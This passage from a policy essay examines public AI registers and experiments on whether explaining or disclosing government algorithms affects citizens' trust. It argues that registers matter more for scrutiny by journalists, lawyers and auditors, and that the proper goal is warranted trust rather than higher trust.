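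Much less is known about who reads registers. De Troya and colleagues report that Rotterdam's Court of Auditors found it unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. The eight participants in their own study were all professionals from municipalities, ombudsman offices and civil society groups. One from an ombudsman's office said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) audited two public AI platforms in Germany for *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* and found that both probably need several changes before they are useful for transparency.

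A small readership limits how much a register can raise public trust. If 2% of residents read an entry and reading it makes them 10 percentage points more likely to trust government AI, the share of all residents who trust it rises by only 0.2 points. An explanation in a decision letter would reach everyone who receives a decision.

### Experiments on access and explanation

Access to an algorithm, which lets outsiders inspect how it works, is easy to confuse with an explanation of its decision. A government gives an explanation when it tells a mother that it has not paid her child benefit because the population register shows the child living abroad. She can check that reason and correct the record without knowing anything about the software.

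In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) had participants read about an automated decision and separately varied whether the algorithm was accessible and whether the government explained it. One scenario was a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and the other was a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have much more. Grimmelikhuijsen measured how trustworthy people found the algorithm and the official who used it.

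Explanation had a clearer effect on trust than access did, and it also partly raised trust in the human decision-maker. But the effects were not robust across the two scenarios, both of which involve serious consequences, so an agency can't assume that an explanation will raise trust in every high-stakes decision.

*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China. Explanation raised trust again, but this time access also had an effect. FORRT's database of replications lists the result as "mixed" in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explanation has now raised trust in two quite different countries, while the effect of access may depend on where people live.

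*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments with a police algorithm that gives people recommendations. It suggests that people may trust the algorithm more when they see the government making an effort to explain it, whatever kind of explanation they get. In the second experiment, with 1,005 people, telling participants what else they could do had a limited but real effect.

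General assurances seem to raise trust less. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a Belgian online experiment by Kleizen and colleagues in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or support for a policy. People's existing privacy concerns and their trust in government or AI were better predictors. A typical register entry is more like that general information than an explanation of a decision about one person. The review also describes a 2024 study in which more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again.

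Candid information can even lower trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,198 people read one of five descriptions for each of three areas of government, which were tax, welfare and bail. One description had people doing the work, and another stressed the benefits of AI. The other three described AI decisions as hard to understand, hard to challenge or hard for a government to stop relying on. Participants then rated statements from 1 to 7, including one about whether they could trust the government to make "quick and good decisions".

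Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust, while those that disclosed the risks lowered it sharply. Trust was low overall, averaging 3.0 across all the descriptions, and 49% of participants wanted the government to use less AI. A register that described risks honestly might therefore lower the 47% in Accenture's survey.

All of these experiments used invented situations or short descriptions. A person who has lost a real benefit has more at stake and may care mainly about getting it back. An agency could run a more realistic test by adding a specific reason to a randomly chosen half of its refusal letters, then comparing trust, appeals and corrected decisions between the two groups.

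Longer discussion may change minds more than a letter does, but it is expensive. Nesta held 18 workshops of about three and a half hours for 137 people on Magic Notes, a tool that writes up social workers' meetings. Afterwards, 74% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Nesta, which promotes this process to public bodies, did not give a figure from before the workshops or results for a comparison group.

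### Registers as a tool for scrutiny

Registers could be worth their cost even if they never affect public trust. The Dutch government lists citizens' advocates, the media and supervisors among the intended readers of its national register. A journalist can learn from an entry that a tool exists and ask for its test results. A lawyer can check whether the law cited in the entry allows what the agency is doing, and an auditor can choose which systems to examine first.

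Registers might have helped with the failures in Australia and the Netherlands. If the Dutch tax authority had listed nationality among its model's inputs, lawyers would have known what to challenge. A compulsory register field for the legal basis would have forced Australian officials to state why they thought Robodebt was lawful. Both examples depend on the agency completing its register entry honestly.

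The Avola register entry falls far short of this. A civil society group would need evidence of wrongdoing to take a case to court, but the entry confirms only that an assessment took place. The group could request the documents, which participants in the study by de Troya and colleagues thought experts were more likely to do than ordinary residents. But it still wouldn't find an error rate, because the municipality has none.

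Registers may also change how agencies behave before anyone reads an entry. For example, an office that has to fill in a field for errors might start counting them. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that preparing entries has a "disciplinary effect" by motivating organisations to take stock of their algorithms, identify risks and check that they have safeguards.

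Governments could judge an AI register by how many errors outsiders find with its help, how many decisions agencies then correct, and how many systems they change or withdraw. These counts would be more informative than a trust survey, although low counts could mean that the systems work well or that nobody is checking them.

### Trust that a system deserves

Accenture treats low trust as a problem for governments to overcome, which is right only where their AI systems deserve more trust than they get. The better aim is warranted trust, meaning that people trust accurate and fair systems and distrust the others.

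Suppose a benefits program wrongly refuses 2,000 people, and those who trust the program accept the refusal while the rest appeal. If 47% trust it, 1,060 people appeal. If a publicity campaign raises trust to 80%, only 400 do. The campaign would improve the government's survey results, but 660 more people would go without money they are owed.

Some of Accenture's advice could make people trust government AI more without making its decisions more accurate. Sisto and colleagues, for example, recommend giving it an "empathetic" persona and voice. The police experiments suggest a similar risk with explanations, since an agency could gain trust from one that is vague or wrong.

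Researchers could test whether people's trust is warranted by showing them two systems, one accurate and one that often makes errors, and randomly varying how much they are told about them. Useful information would raise trust in the accurate system and lower it in the other. Accenture could make a simpler comparison in its next survey by asking residents how much they trust named services with audited error rates and checking whether they trust the more accurate ones more.
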